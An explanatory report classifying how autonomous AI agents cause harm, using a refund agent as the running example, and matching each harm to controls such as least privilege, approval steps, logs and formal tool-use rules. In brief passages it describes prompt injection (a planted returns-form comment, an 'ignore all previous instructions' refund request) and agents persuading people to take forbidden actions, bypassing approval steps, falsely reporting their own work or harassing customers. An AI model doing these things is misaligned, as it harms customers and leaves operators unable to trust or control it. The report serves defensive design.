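# How autonomous AI agents cause harm: seven categories and the controls that answer them

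## Seven ways an agent can cause harm

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a user's goal, using tools. When a customer asks a chatbot about a refund, the chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can look up the order, issue the refund and write to the customer without a person stepping in. Most current agents are built on a large language model, as chatbots are, and the software around the model lets them act.

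There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes common features, namely some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. The term "agentic AI" is even looser. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves it for groups of coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective, while the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from five countries, applies it to one agent or many. A single agent can cause every kind of harm described here.

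### From a request to an action

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds, send email, and edit and delete customer records. Under the shop's rules, it may refund up to $200 on its own and must pass any account with a fraud alert to a member of staff.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived cracked. The model inside the shop's agent can act only through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software that name a tool and its inputs. To issue a refund, for instance, it names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the loop. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, and the software runs the operation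 and returns the result. The model then either makes another call or writes a final answer, which ends the loop. The cracked kettle takes three calls to find the order, refund it and email the customer.

The model never receives the code behind a tool, only a description of the tool and whatever result comes back. If the confirmation of a refund gets lost on the way, the model may have no sign that the money moved. The arrangement also helps the shop, because its own software sits between the request and the action and can block the action. Some tools work differently. Anthropic runs web search and some others on its own servers, and the operation is usually over before its customer's software receives any notice of it.

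### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how much it decides and does between human interventions. The two vary separately. If the shop let its agent only read orders, but left it free to investigate complaints however it liked, the agent would have a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can delete any record, but needs a clerk to confirm each deletion, has a large action-space and very little autonomy.

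IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, from most to least. In the first, a clerk reviews and approves every step the refund agent proposes. In the second, the agent waits for consent at significant steps, such as before any payment, and the clerk can take over at any time. In the third, the agent waits only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount or the deletion of a database. In the fourth, the agent acts without waiting for approval, though the shop may audit its work afterwards.

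IMDA treats the range of an agent's actions, and how easily the operator can reverse them, as factors in how severe a harm will be. It treats autonomy as a factor in how likely the harm is, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure. A shop worried about the worst case should therefore look first at the agent's tools and permissions.

The list of tools can understate the action-space. The refund agent has no tool for changing stock levels, but it can email the warehouse and ask. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warned that an agent unable to take a forbidden action itself might write to a person and persuade them to take it.

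### The seven categories

A *wrong action* is one that is mistaken or that the agent had no authority to take. Suppose a customer with two open orders complains about the kettle, and the agent refunds the armchair because it called the right tool with the wrong order number. That action is mistaken. If the customer is instead owed $900 for the armchair and the agent refunds it, the action is accurate but unauthorised if the shop's limit is $200. IMDA lists erroneous and unauthorised actions separately.

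*Harmful inaction* is failure to take a step that the task, a rule or a duty required. For example, the shop's fraud-screening service puts an alert on an account that a thief has taken over. The agent reads the alert and does nothing, and the thief keeps ordering. This counts as a harm by the agent because the shop's rule about alerts required it to act. Without such a requirement, this would be just one of the countless things the agent didn't do. Omissions are hard to find afterwards because a record of tool calls doesn't include calls the agent failed to make.

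*Harmful repetition* occurs when an agent repeats an action that was right the first time and the repeat does damage. If the agent sends the same refund request twice, for example, the customer may get the money twice. This can happen simply because a confirmation was lost and the agent assumed the request had failed. Other actions are safe to repeat, such as setting a customer's postcode to the same value again. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools, provides a label that suppliers can use to mark their tools as idempotent.

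*Improper disclosure* means passing information to someone who should not have it in that setting. For example, an agent might open the wrong record because two customers share a surname, then email one of them the other's home address. The same address is fine on a courier's label, so whether a disclosure is improper depends on who receives the information and why. This can happen without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that a model may send a connected tool more data than the user expected or intended.

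*Discrimination* is treating people worse because of a protected trait, such as ethnic origin or sex, or applying a rule that burdens one group without justification. The refund agent might refuse more often when a customer's name suggests a particular origin. Or it might apply one rule to everyone, such as rejecting complaints in clumsy English, and so refuse recent immigrants far more often than other customers with equally valid complaints. Each refusal can come with a plausible reason, so the difference shows only when someone compares many decisions.

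A *false claim* is an untrue statement on which someone may rely, and an agent needs no tool beyond email to make one. Suppose a customer asks about a sale item and the agent replies that the shop takes returns for 90 days. The shop has no such policy, and the customer finds out on day 60. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies attribute such inventions to training, because developers typically train language models to produce output resembling material that people rated highly, rather than to recognise where their knowledge ends. An agent can also make false claims about its own work. If the refund call fails and the agent writes that the money is on its way, the customer waits and the shop has no reason to look for a fault.

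*Destructive change* is deletion or overwriting that is hard or impossible to undo. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to remove a duplicate customer record. The agent picks the order table by mistake and sends the delete tool a condition that matches every row, which erases all the shop's orders. The tool could reach the orders only because the shop's developers had given it permission on the whole database, which was quicker than listing what it needed. The Model Context Protocol has labels that distinguish destructive changes from additive ones, such as adding a note to an order. Under the standard, a tool with no labels counts as one that can destroy data and for which repeating a call is unsafe.

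One event can belong to several categories. The wiped table and the second refund, for example, are also wrong actions. The narrower category is usually more useful, because a measure against paying twice is very different from a measure against deletion. Other lists divide the risks differently. IMDA's has five types, with none for inaction or false claims.

### Who bears the harm, and how it comes about

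Harm can fall on the user, who gives the agent its goal, on the operator, who runs the agent, or on third parties. At the shop, the customer who writes in is usually the user and the shop is the operator. The armchair refund costs the shop money, and the invented returns policy harms the customer. When the agent emails out a home address, it harms the person who lives there, who may not have been in touch with the shop for months. The wiped order table hurts the shop first, and then everyone waiting for a parcel. Third parties have already been harmed in real cases. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not reverse the removal.

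Any of the seven kinds of harm can result from a mistake, an attacker's manipulation or a user's intent. Shavit and colleagues call these causes failures, vulnerabilities and abuses, respectively. The best-known form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where the agent will read it. It works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in the material it is processing.

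The double refund can have any of the three origins. It is a mistake if the agent repeats the refund because a confirmation got lost. It is manipulation if someone writes in the comments box of a returns form that the payment system needs every refund sent twice, and the agent complies while processing the day's returns for a clerk. It is the user's intent if a customer who already has the money tells the agent that it never arrived.

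The harmful user may also work for the operator. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Similarly, a manager at the shop could tell the refund agent to be stricter with customers from certain neighbourhoods.

The source of a harm affects which remedy will work. A more capable model may confuse fewer orders, but a model that follows instructions faithfully doesn't protect against a user who gives it harmful ones. A refund cap enforced by the payment software limits the loss in all three cases.

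### Prevent, detect, repair

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or repairs a harm. Access limits prevent harm by restricting what an agent can see, use or change. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The refund agent needs to read orders but not to delete them. If the shop had withheld permission to delete orders, the clerk's request would have ended in an error message.

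Guardrails are checks on an agent's behaviour before, during or after it acts. A guardrail that acts too late to prevent harm can only detect it. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order. Others are models, such as a classifier that searches incoming messages for signs of prompt injection. In an example from OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a message telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000 has to pass several filters before the refund tool runs. The guide recommends using several guardrails together, since one alone is unlikely to be enough.

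The shop could also tell the agent what to do. An instruction is a rule that the operator gives the model in words, and the model may not follow it. An enforced control is a limit that software outside the model applies, so it holds whatever the model decides. For an agent that might offer a refund it should not, OpenAI calls clearer prompts, with documented policies and examples, the best mitigation. IMDA prefers fixed limits to prompts, especially for higher-risk actions. IMDA's advice is better wherever the shop can state the limit exactly, as with a refund tool that rejects anything above $200. But no simple rule in the payment software can determine whether a photograph really shows a cracked kettle. For that, the shop depends on instructions and on models that check other models, which IMDA accepts for risks that fixed rules cannot capture.

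An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's consent. OpenAI suggests one for cancelling orders, issuing large refunds and making payments. The step depends on the person reading each request carefully, and a clerk with two hundred requests may start approving them unread. IMDA advises operators to track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, since few rejections or very quick answers may indicate rubber-stamping. Tool labels can help software decide when to ask for approval, but the Model Context Protocol project treats them as hints, because a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

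Logs record what the agent did, which helps people detect harm and repair it. A shop that finds a double refund, for example, needs the log to learn how many others there were. The agent should not be able to alter the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends preventing agents from writing to logs and holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it. Shavit and colleagues add that actions people see only afterwards, in the logs, should be easier to reverse than actions that wait for approval.

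Backups are copies of data that the operator keeps to restore what an agent has deleted or overwritten, and they are of little use if the agent can delete them too. A copy from midnight restores the order table as it stood then, without the morning's orders. A backup cannot recall a sent email, so the shop's controls for keeping one customer's address from another have to work before the message goes out.

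## Where the categories come from and what they miss

Three of the seven categories (acting wrongly, failing to act and acting again) are older than AI agents. Engineers who studied accidents in power stations, chemical works and aircraft used them to name ways a person or a machine can go wrong. The other four (improper disclosure, discrimination, false claims and destructive change) describe what gets damaged. Mixing the two kinds makes the categories overlap, and some harms fit none of them well.

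### Research on human error

The basic division is between errors of omission, in which a person skips a step, and errors of commission, in which a person performs a step wrongly. Choosing the wrong switch from a row of similar ones is an error of commission, and so is turning the right switch at the wrong moment. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out a method for estimating how often plant operators make each kind of error.

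The psychologist Erik Hollnagel published a more detailed list of nine basic forms in 1993, which *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) reprints. A person can start an action too early or too late, finish it too early or too late, omit it, jump ahead to a later step, go back to an earlier one, repeat the last one, or do something that was never in the plan. More complicated errors combine these. For instance, swapping two neighbouring steps means jumping ahead and then going back.

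Hollnagel called the forms phenotypes because an observer can see them without knowing what the person was thinking. That makes them easy to apply to agents. An observer can tell from the shop's log that the refund tool ran twice, even if the model's explanation of why is wrong.

James Reason, another psychologist, had sorted errors by cause in 1990. One of his causes is perceptual confusion, which means doing the right thing to the wrong object because two objects look alike. This fairly describes the agent that refunds the armchair instead of the kettle. Reason also traced both some omissions and some repetitions to badly timed checks on one's own progress. Similarly, an agent that has lost a payment confirmation may refund again or wrongly assume that it has sent the money. But Reason was describing lapses of human attention, and there are no grounds to expect all of them in a language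 model.

### Guide words and unsafe control actions

A hazard analysis is a methodical search, before any accident, for the ways a system could cause loss. Chemical engineers developed one of the best-known methods, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Its international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team takes one part of a plant and one quantity, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines that quantity with a series of guide words: "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". "No flow" might mean a blocked pipe. For each combination, the team looks for causes and consequences and decides whether the existing protection is good enough.

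The guide words also apply to a refund. "More" is $90 instead of $40. "Part of" is a refund without the email, and "other than" is the armchair. "Reverse" is a charge to the customer's card, which could happen if the payment tool accepts negative amounts. A developer using the seven categories would file that charge under wrong action, but that name wouldn't have prompted them to think of it.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) suits software better because the analyst examines commands instead of physical quantities. Thomas (2020) describes four steps in *STPA Introduction*. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what (including human operators and managers), looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out how each could happen.

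The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. It describes four types, illustrated mainly with an aircraft's automatic brakes: not giving a command (the brakes don't engage after landing), giving it (they engage during takeoff), giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order (they engage too late), and stopping it too soon or applying it too long (they release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed).

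The same four types apply to the refund call as follows:

- *Not given.* The shop owes the customer $40, and the agent closes the complaint without paying.
- *Given.* The agent pays for a kettle that arrived intact.
- *Wrong time or order.* The agent pays before the fraud check has finished.
- *Wrong duration.* This does not apply, because a refund is over in an instant. It would apply to a hold on a suspicious account, which the agent could lift too soon or leave in place for weeks.

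STPA treats a second refund for the same order as a command given in an unsafe context, rather than making repetition one of the four. Leveson and Thomas say an analyst may include previous actions in the context. The shop still has a practical reason to treat repetition separately, because software can recognise a repeated request without judging whether the customer deserved the money.

Leveson and Thomas call their four types "provably complete". The claim is plausible, because a command either goes out or it doesn't, and one that goes out can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim is about types, which help only with commands the analyst has listed. An aircraft's brake controller has a short list of commands, while the refund agent can email anything to anyone, so its list has no obvious end.

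A complete analysis also depends on how well each entry is filled in. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model drafts an STPA. The software creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type, and the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it cannot leave out inaction. The researchers then had models use the tool to analyse the tool itself. The analyses by two strong models covered 26 of the 29 safety principles the researchers looked for, and those by a weaker pair covered 15.

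### A checklist of six

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) turns the four types into a six-part checklist for software that contains machine learning. For each action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early.

A single refund is instantaneous, so a series of refunds makes a better test. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the kettle and the shop asks its agent to refund the 300 people who bought one from the faulty batch.

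| Checklist item | What could happen in the recall | Nearest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The agent leaves out a buyer whose card has expired | Harmful inaction |
| Incorrect | It refunds $140 for a $40 kettle | Wrong action |
| Mistimed | It starts before the manufacturer has confirmed which batch is faulty | Wrong action, loosely |
| Out of order | It refunds a buyer and only then reads the fraud alert on the account | Wrong action, loosely |
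| Prolonged | It carries on into the next batch, which is sound | Wrong action |
| Stopped early | It stops after 210 buyers and reports no problem | Harmful inaction and a false claim |

The checklist includes timing and order, which none of the seven categories covers. But it has no item for repetition, so a developer could go through all six items without thinking of the buyer who gets $40 twice.

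Hong and colleagues tried the approach on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 145 possible losses to 20 groups of people and 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. They merged the hazards into 50, some of them far from obvious, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. They then applied the six-part checklist to one action, a data scientist changing the chatbot's model or its instructions, and found that an upgrade could come too early, before anyone had tested it, or too late. The example illustrates that the method identifies hazards people might otherwise overlook. They did not test whether it prevents harm in a running product.

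### Two questions in one list

In STPA, the analyst lists losses first and unsafe actions later, then links each action to the hazards it could cause, so what the system did and what was harmed are separate entries. The seven categories put both in one list. Wrong action, harmful inaction and harmful repetition describe what the agent did or failed to do, while improper disclosure, discrimination, false claim and destructive change describe damage to privacy, equal treatment, truth and property (here mostly data).

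A single mistake can fall into several categories. For example, a customer named Park writes that her kettle leaks. The agent searches by surname, opens the record of a different Park, refunds his order, and emails her that the money is on its way, quoting his home address.

Refunding the wrong order is a wrong action, and failing to send the refund the shop owes her is harmful inaction. Quoting the address is an improper disclosure. Telling her that her money is on its way is a false claim. A fifth label, discrimination, may also apply. A few surnames cover a large share of Koreans, so an agent that searches by surname will mix up Korean customers more often than most others. If the shop compared a year of such errors, it might find that the search rule was discriminatory.

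The division between behaviour and damage is imperfect. A false claim is classed as damage, but making one is also something an agent does. Each kind of damage can also result from an omission. For example, an agent that should have closed a shared folder of customer records but left it open has disclosed them without sending anything. Still, asking about behaviour and damage separately reveals that none of the four damage categories covers lost money, such as the $40 the shop lost to the wrong Park.

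The overlap matters more for counting incidents than for designing an agent. Someone designing the refund agent loses a few minutes by considering the same email under two headings, but one reviewer could record the Park case once and another could record it five times.

### When doing nothing is a harm

Inaction is the hardest of the three forms of behaviour to identify. Unlike a wrong refund, which is an event with a time and an amount, an omission exists only by comparison with something that should have happened.

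Bolton points out that Hollnagel's whole list depends on a normative plan, a description of the steps a person ought to take. Without one, you can't tell an omitted step from one that was never needed. Pilots and plant operators usually have written procedures, but an agent often makes up its steps as it goes. Its own plan is then a poor standard, because the plan may also leave out the crucial step. The standard has to come from outside the agent, which is why the definition of harmful inaction refers to a task, a rule or a duty.

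An analyst using STPA instead checks whether leaving out a step leads to a hazard, whether or not anyone planned that step. Say forty customers report in one week that the same kettle gives electric shocks. The agent refunds each of them correctly but tells nobody at the shop. If no rule covers repeated complaints, the agent has omitted no planned step. The analyst would still record "does not alert staff when many customers report the same danger" as an unsafe control action.

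The STPA standard is too broad. Almost any loss has some step that could have prevented it, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case and to record an unsafe action even where a safeguard exists. This makes sense when designing a system, but it is a harsh way to judge one afterwards. The narrower definition limits the category to steps that somebody could have expected. The two standards work together if the shop does its analysis early. It finds the missing alert and writes a rule about repeated complaints, and from then on staying silent about them counts as a failure.

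### The case against flat lists

*AgentDoG*, a January 2026 paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that flat lists of agent risks, which set all their categories side by side, confuse where a risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm follows. Its standard example is a list that presents prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives, even though the injection may have caused the access. These distinctions are hard to apply consistently, and the paper itself treats unauthorised access as a consequence in its introduction and as a way of behaving in a later section.

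The researchers' remedy is to give every unsafe run of an agent three labels:

- *Risk source*, with 8 labels, such as a malicious user, a hidden instruction on a web page, a corrupted reply from a tool, or a failure of the model itself.
- *Failure mode*, with 14 labels, such as acting without confirmation, giving a tool the wrong inputs, failing to act, or disclosing information.
- *Real-world harm*, with 10 labels, including harm to privacy, finances, health, reputation and fairness.

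In the Park case, the source is the model itself, the failure mode is a wrong input to a tool, and the harm is a loss of privacy, or perhaps a financial loss. The scheme allows only one main label per dimension, so cases with several simultaneous harms remain a problem. There is also still some overlap between dimensions. Disclosure is a failure mode while harm to privacy is a consequence, and inaction appears in the descriptions of both.

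The researchers generated 500 records of agents at work, half of them unsafe, to test whether models can apply the labels. They also trained small models to label records. In May, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reported results for newer models on a larger set with 497 unsafe records. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| | Risk source | Failure mode | Real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, if labels are evenly spread | 13% | 7% | 10% |
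| Best general model on each, January | 42% | 22% | 38% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters, January | 82% | 32% | 58% |
| Best general model (GPT-5.4), May | 34% | 14% | 30% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion parameters, May | 75% | 28% | 63% |

The January and May rows are not directly comparable because the May set was harder. The earlier AgentDoG model got only 17% of failure modes right on the May set.

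Models were much better at the simpler task of classifying a run as safe or unsafe. On the January set, GPT-5.2 did this with 90% accuracy but identified the right failure mode in only 20% of the unsafe runs. The researchers suggest that general models lack training on such fine distinctions. The specialised models were trained on them, using data from the same process that produced the test, so part of their lead may come from having learned the researchers' way of labelling.

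The reference labels may also be flawed. The researchers set them by a vote among four models, with people settling ties. Three of those models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ, also took the test, and they matched the reference failure modes only 14 to 20% of the time. They had a separate annotation guide when they voted, which may explain some of the difference. But because they so rarely matched labels they had helped set, the boundaries between the categories are probably unclear.

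One of the paper's own cases is hard to classify because it fits two labels. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei, and the contact list has three people with that name. The agent guesses that the user means a colleague and pays him. This is both an action without confirmation and flawed reasoning, which the scheme labels separately.

The detailed labels have one demonstrated benefit, which is more accurate verdicts. When the researchers trained a single model both to give a verdict and to diagnose the failure, its verdicts on the May set were right 78% of the time, against 72% for the version without the diagnosis. The model identified under 10% of failure modes correctly, but learning to attempt the diagnoses seems to have improved its verdicts.

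Flat lists are quick to use. A developer adding a tool to the refund agent can run through seven categories in a few minutes, whereas the three dimensions allow 1,120 combinations. The AgentDoG experiments measured how well models sort records of finished runs, which is different from helping a person think of hazards before launch. When a person is looking for hazards, overlap between categories does little damage, provided nobody treats the number of categories as the number of separate harms. An investigator working out what caused the Park case would do better with the three dimensions, or at least with separate notes on cause, behaviour and damage.

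### Two lists with other purposes

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, based its list on failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, then revised it after interviews with outside developers. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new with agents from those already familiar in other AI systems.

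Discrimination and false claims are familiar failures because chatbots had both, although Microsoft expects them to matter more in agents. The new failures include breakdowns in communication between agents, which the seven categories do not name. Separating familiar failures from new ones helps a security team decide where its existing tests will fall short, but whether a failure is new makes no difference to the man whose address the agent sent to a stranger. *AgentDoG* also criticises the split between security and safety, because one event can easily involve both.

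*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) divides harms by the operator's intent. Where the operator meant no harm, it sorts them by the source of the failure: the agent, the operator's own configuration, or something in the environment such as a planted instruction. Where the operator did mean harm, it sorts them by target, which may be a computer system, a person, a group, a shared resource such as an open encyclopedia, or another AI system. This structure follows from the paper's aim of tracing a harmful agent to the account behind it. Only a malicious operator will try to hide, so the tracing method has to change with the intent.

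Unlike the seven categories, the scheme has no entry for inaction. When an agent fails to act, an outsider may have no message or request to trace.

### What the seven leave out

Bad timing is the clearest omission. If an agent issues a refund six weeks late, the delay counts as harmful inaction until the refund arrives, but the case is hard to classify afterwards. A refund sent before the fraud check finishes could be classed as a wrong action, but that label directs attention to the amount and the recipient, which may both be correct.

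The categories also miss waste. *AgentDoG* has a label for an agent that completes its task correctly but uses far too much time, computing power or money. The refund agent might reread a customer's entire order history before answering each message, and nobody would notice until the bill came. Waste can also affect outsiders. Chocron and colleagues describe a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends another company's system millions of queries an hour and slows it down for everyone else. This is close to harmful repetition, although each query may be for a different price.

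The example of a customer-retention agent is harder to place. Its operator tells it to reduce cancellations, it finds that guilt-laden messages work, and it escalates until the messages amount to harassment. Each message might be accurate, and the agent had permission to contact customers. The harm is distress, and none of the seven categories names distress or physical injury. "Wrong action" is broad enough to cover almost anything an agent does badly, so the list can look complete even though it doesn't alert a developer to either harm.

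More detailed lists also have gaps, and they go out of date faster. Four months after *AgentDoG*, *AgentDoG 1.5* kept the three dimensions but added labels for two newer settings: Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an agent that keeps information between sessions and works across many applications. The new labels included bypassing an approval step and destroying files in a coding workspace. In January, *AgentDoG* had no separate label for destructive change, one of the seven categories.

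Harm that arises only between agents is the hardest gap to close, because each of the seven categories describes something a single agent does or fails to do. Suppose the shop runs one refund agent for email and another for live chat, and a customer reports the cracked kettle to both. Each agent checks its own records, finds no earlier refund and pays $40. Neither has repeated an action or exceeded its authority, and a reviewer checking either one alone would find nothing wrong. Leveson and Thomas warn about this arrangement, in which two controllers act on the same process without communicating and each makes assumptions about the other. An analyst using STPA might catch it in the diagram of who controls what, where two arrows would lead to the same customer's refund and none would connect the agents.

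## Which control answers which harm

A control works best where the information that reveals the harm is available in time to stop it, and that place differs by category. When the shop's email and live-chat agents each refund the same cracked kettle, a better model in either one doesn't help, because neither agent has a record of the other's refund. But both refunds pass through the same payment software, which could add up the refunds on each order and reject any that takes the total above what the customer paid.

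### Where to intervene

A wrong refund reaches the payment software as an ordinary tool call. Before running it, the software can check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in and that the amount is within the agent's $200 limit. But if a customer bought both a kettle and an armchair, the software can't check which one she complained about. To catch that mistake, the agent could tell her which item it plans to refund and for how much, then wait for her to confirm.

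Harmful inaction produces no tool call to check, so the control has to start from the event that required the agent to act. For example, when the fraud service puts an alert on an account, it can also start a timer. If the agent has neither frozen the account nor told a member of staff within ten minutes, the software sends the alert to a clerk.

The shop can guard against repetition with an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the payment system carries it out only once. Two agents would probably attach different keys, so the shop also needs the cap on total refunds. The cap wouldn't stop a $15 goodwill payment from going out twice on a $40 order, but a daily comparison of payments with complaints could find the duplicate.

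Disclosure is easiest to prevent before the data reaches the model. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent can't leak them because it receives only reference numbers that mean nothing to an outsider. Similarly, the refund agent could have the courier's software print a label without receiving the address.

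The shop can guard against discrimination by removing customers' names from what the model receives, but this won't stop a rule against clumsy English. To find such a rule, the shop has to compare refusals across groups of customers with equally valid complaints, which means knowing or estimating their backgrounds. It has good reasons not to hold that data. Leaving decisions to people only partly solves the problem. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's collection, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters, but its agents score the candidates, and a recruiter who follows those scores passes on any bias in them.

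The simplest control for an agent's false claims about its own work is to have ordinary software write the message. After a refund, the software fills in a fixed message from the payment record, so customers aren't told about a refund that didn't go through. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls this a response template. Open questions need a different control. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent answers security questionnaires, uses a second model to check each answer against the evidence, and stops the run after three failed attempts. The company also found that the agent was relying on expired documents, so it labelled every document with its version and expiry date.

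Permissions set before the agent starts work are the best way to stop a destructive change. If an agent needs to delete records, the delete tool can move them to a holding area for 30 days instead of erasing them.

| Category | Point of intervention | Prevention | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The tool call, before it runs | Checks on owner, amount and order of steps; approval of large payments | Staff review a sample of finished cases | Reverse the action and carry out the right one |
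| Harmful inaction | The event that creates the duty | Software that requires the next step before a case can close | Timer that sends neglected cases to staff | Take the step late and make up for the delay |
| Harmful repetition | The system that receives the request | Idempotency key; cap on the total per order | Daily comparison of payments with complaints | Recover the extra payment |
| Improper disclosure | Before data reaches the model, or before a message leaves | Withholding data the task doesn't need; blocking private data by label | Search of sent messages for other people's details | Warn the person affected; ask the recipient to delete the message |
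| Discrimination | The decision rule, then decisions in bulk | Removing irrelevant traits and unjustified rules | Comparison of outcomes between groups | Decide the affected cases again |
| False claim | Before the message leaves | Fixed messages filled from records | Comparison of messages with logs and policies | Correct the claim; honour it if someone relied on it |
| Destructive change | Permissions, before the agent starts | No power to delete, or only a reversible one | Alert on an unusual number of deletions | Restore from a backup the agent can't reach |

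Disclosure is the hardest of the seven harms to repair, so money spent on it should go to prevention. For discrimination, the money should go to comparing outcomes, because no check on a single tool call will reliably prevent it and an organization that doesn't compare outcomes may never learn that it has a problem.

### Required actions as well as forbidden ones

Most preventive controls can forbid an action but can't require one. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose rules that can do both. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools to list events, change an event and send email.

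The user adds an appointment at noon tomorrow for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. No attacker is involved and every tool works as it should, but the agent includes details of the appointment when it emails the colleagues about the change.

To anticipate such cases, the researchers adapt STPA, a hazard analysis method built around unsafe commands. They list the people the agent affects, ask what each of them values, and count a failure to provide it as a loss. The user values privacy and Bob values timely notice, so a leak and a late message are both losses. From these losses they derive two requirements, then rewrite each as a specification that software can check.

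| | Requirement in words | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Emails about a change contain only the essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to anyone not attending. Anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data private to its recipient |
| Notice | After changing an event, the agent promptly tells all other attendees | One email to every attendee directly follows each change |

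The formal versions leave less to judgement. "Promptly" becomes "directly", and nobody has to decide whether a medical reason counts as private. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so its title must be kept private from him, and so must any sentence derived from the title, such as "she has to see a doctor".

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers:

- *Blocklist.* The software always refuses certain flows, such as private data going into an email.
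- *Mustlist.* Certain steps have to happen. After each change to an event, the agent must email every attendee once.
- *Allowlist.* Certain steps need no confirmation, such as the first email to each attendee after a change.
- *Confirmation.* The user decides unclear or high-stakes cases, such as whether an email may include private information.

Suppose the agent moves the meeting and then stops before sending the emails, so Bob turns up at noon to an empty room. A blocklist can't prevent this, because it applies only to calls the agent proposes, and the agent never proposed sending the emails. Under the mustlist, moving the meeting creates an obligation that stays open until the emails go out. Software could keep the run from ending until then, or send Bob a standard message itself. The shop could enforce its rule about fraud alerts in the same way.

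The tiers can also conflict. As a cautious option, Doshi and colleagues suggest blocking all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent normally has to list events to find a clash. If it then moves the meeting, the mustlist requires an email that the blocklist blocks, so a control against disclosure causes an omission. The researchers' more flexible option satisfies both rules by hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

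### Labels on data, and what a proof covers

The privacy rule relies on information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data, carries the label along when a program copies or combines the data, and checks it against the destination. For example, an event title might be labeled "confidentiality: private" and the email tool "external write". The software can then block an email containing the title without understanding what the title means. A label can also record doubt, so that the software asks the user when it is unclear whether some text identifies a person.

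The Model Context Protocol already has optional hints about tools, but optional hints can't support a guarantee. Doshi and colleagues would require suppliers to declare at least what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on labels for tools it built itself, but somebody would have to certify tools from an open market.

Language models make the tracking harder. In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace which variable went into which message. An agent puts the results of all its tool calls into one body of text, and the model draws on all of it when it writes. Once the agent has read one private title, strict tracking has to treat every later email as private, including the harmless ones. Looser tracking estimates which data influenced which sentence, and those estimates can be wrong.

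The researchers tested their design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. They modeled the calendar agent's tools, messages and message labels, and the Alloy software searched every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that put private data in an external email, but with them it found none. The rules still allowed useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and telling the participants.

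This shows that the rules are consistent and that, in the modelled world, no sequence up to that length can cause a leak. It doesn't show that a working calendar agent is safe, because longer sequences were not checked and the rules would not block a title that someone had wrongly labelled public. The software to intercept real tool calls was still only planned when the paper appeared.

### Instructions against enforced controls

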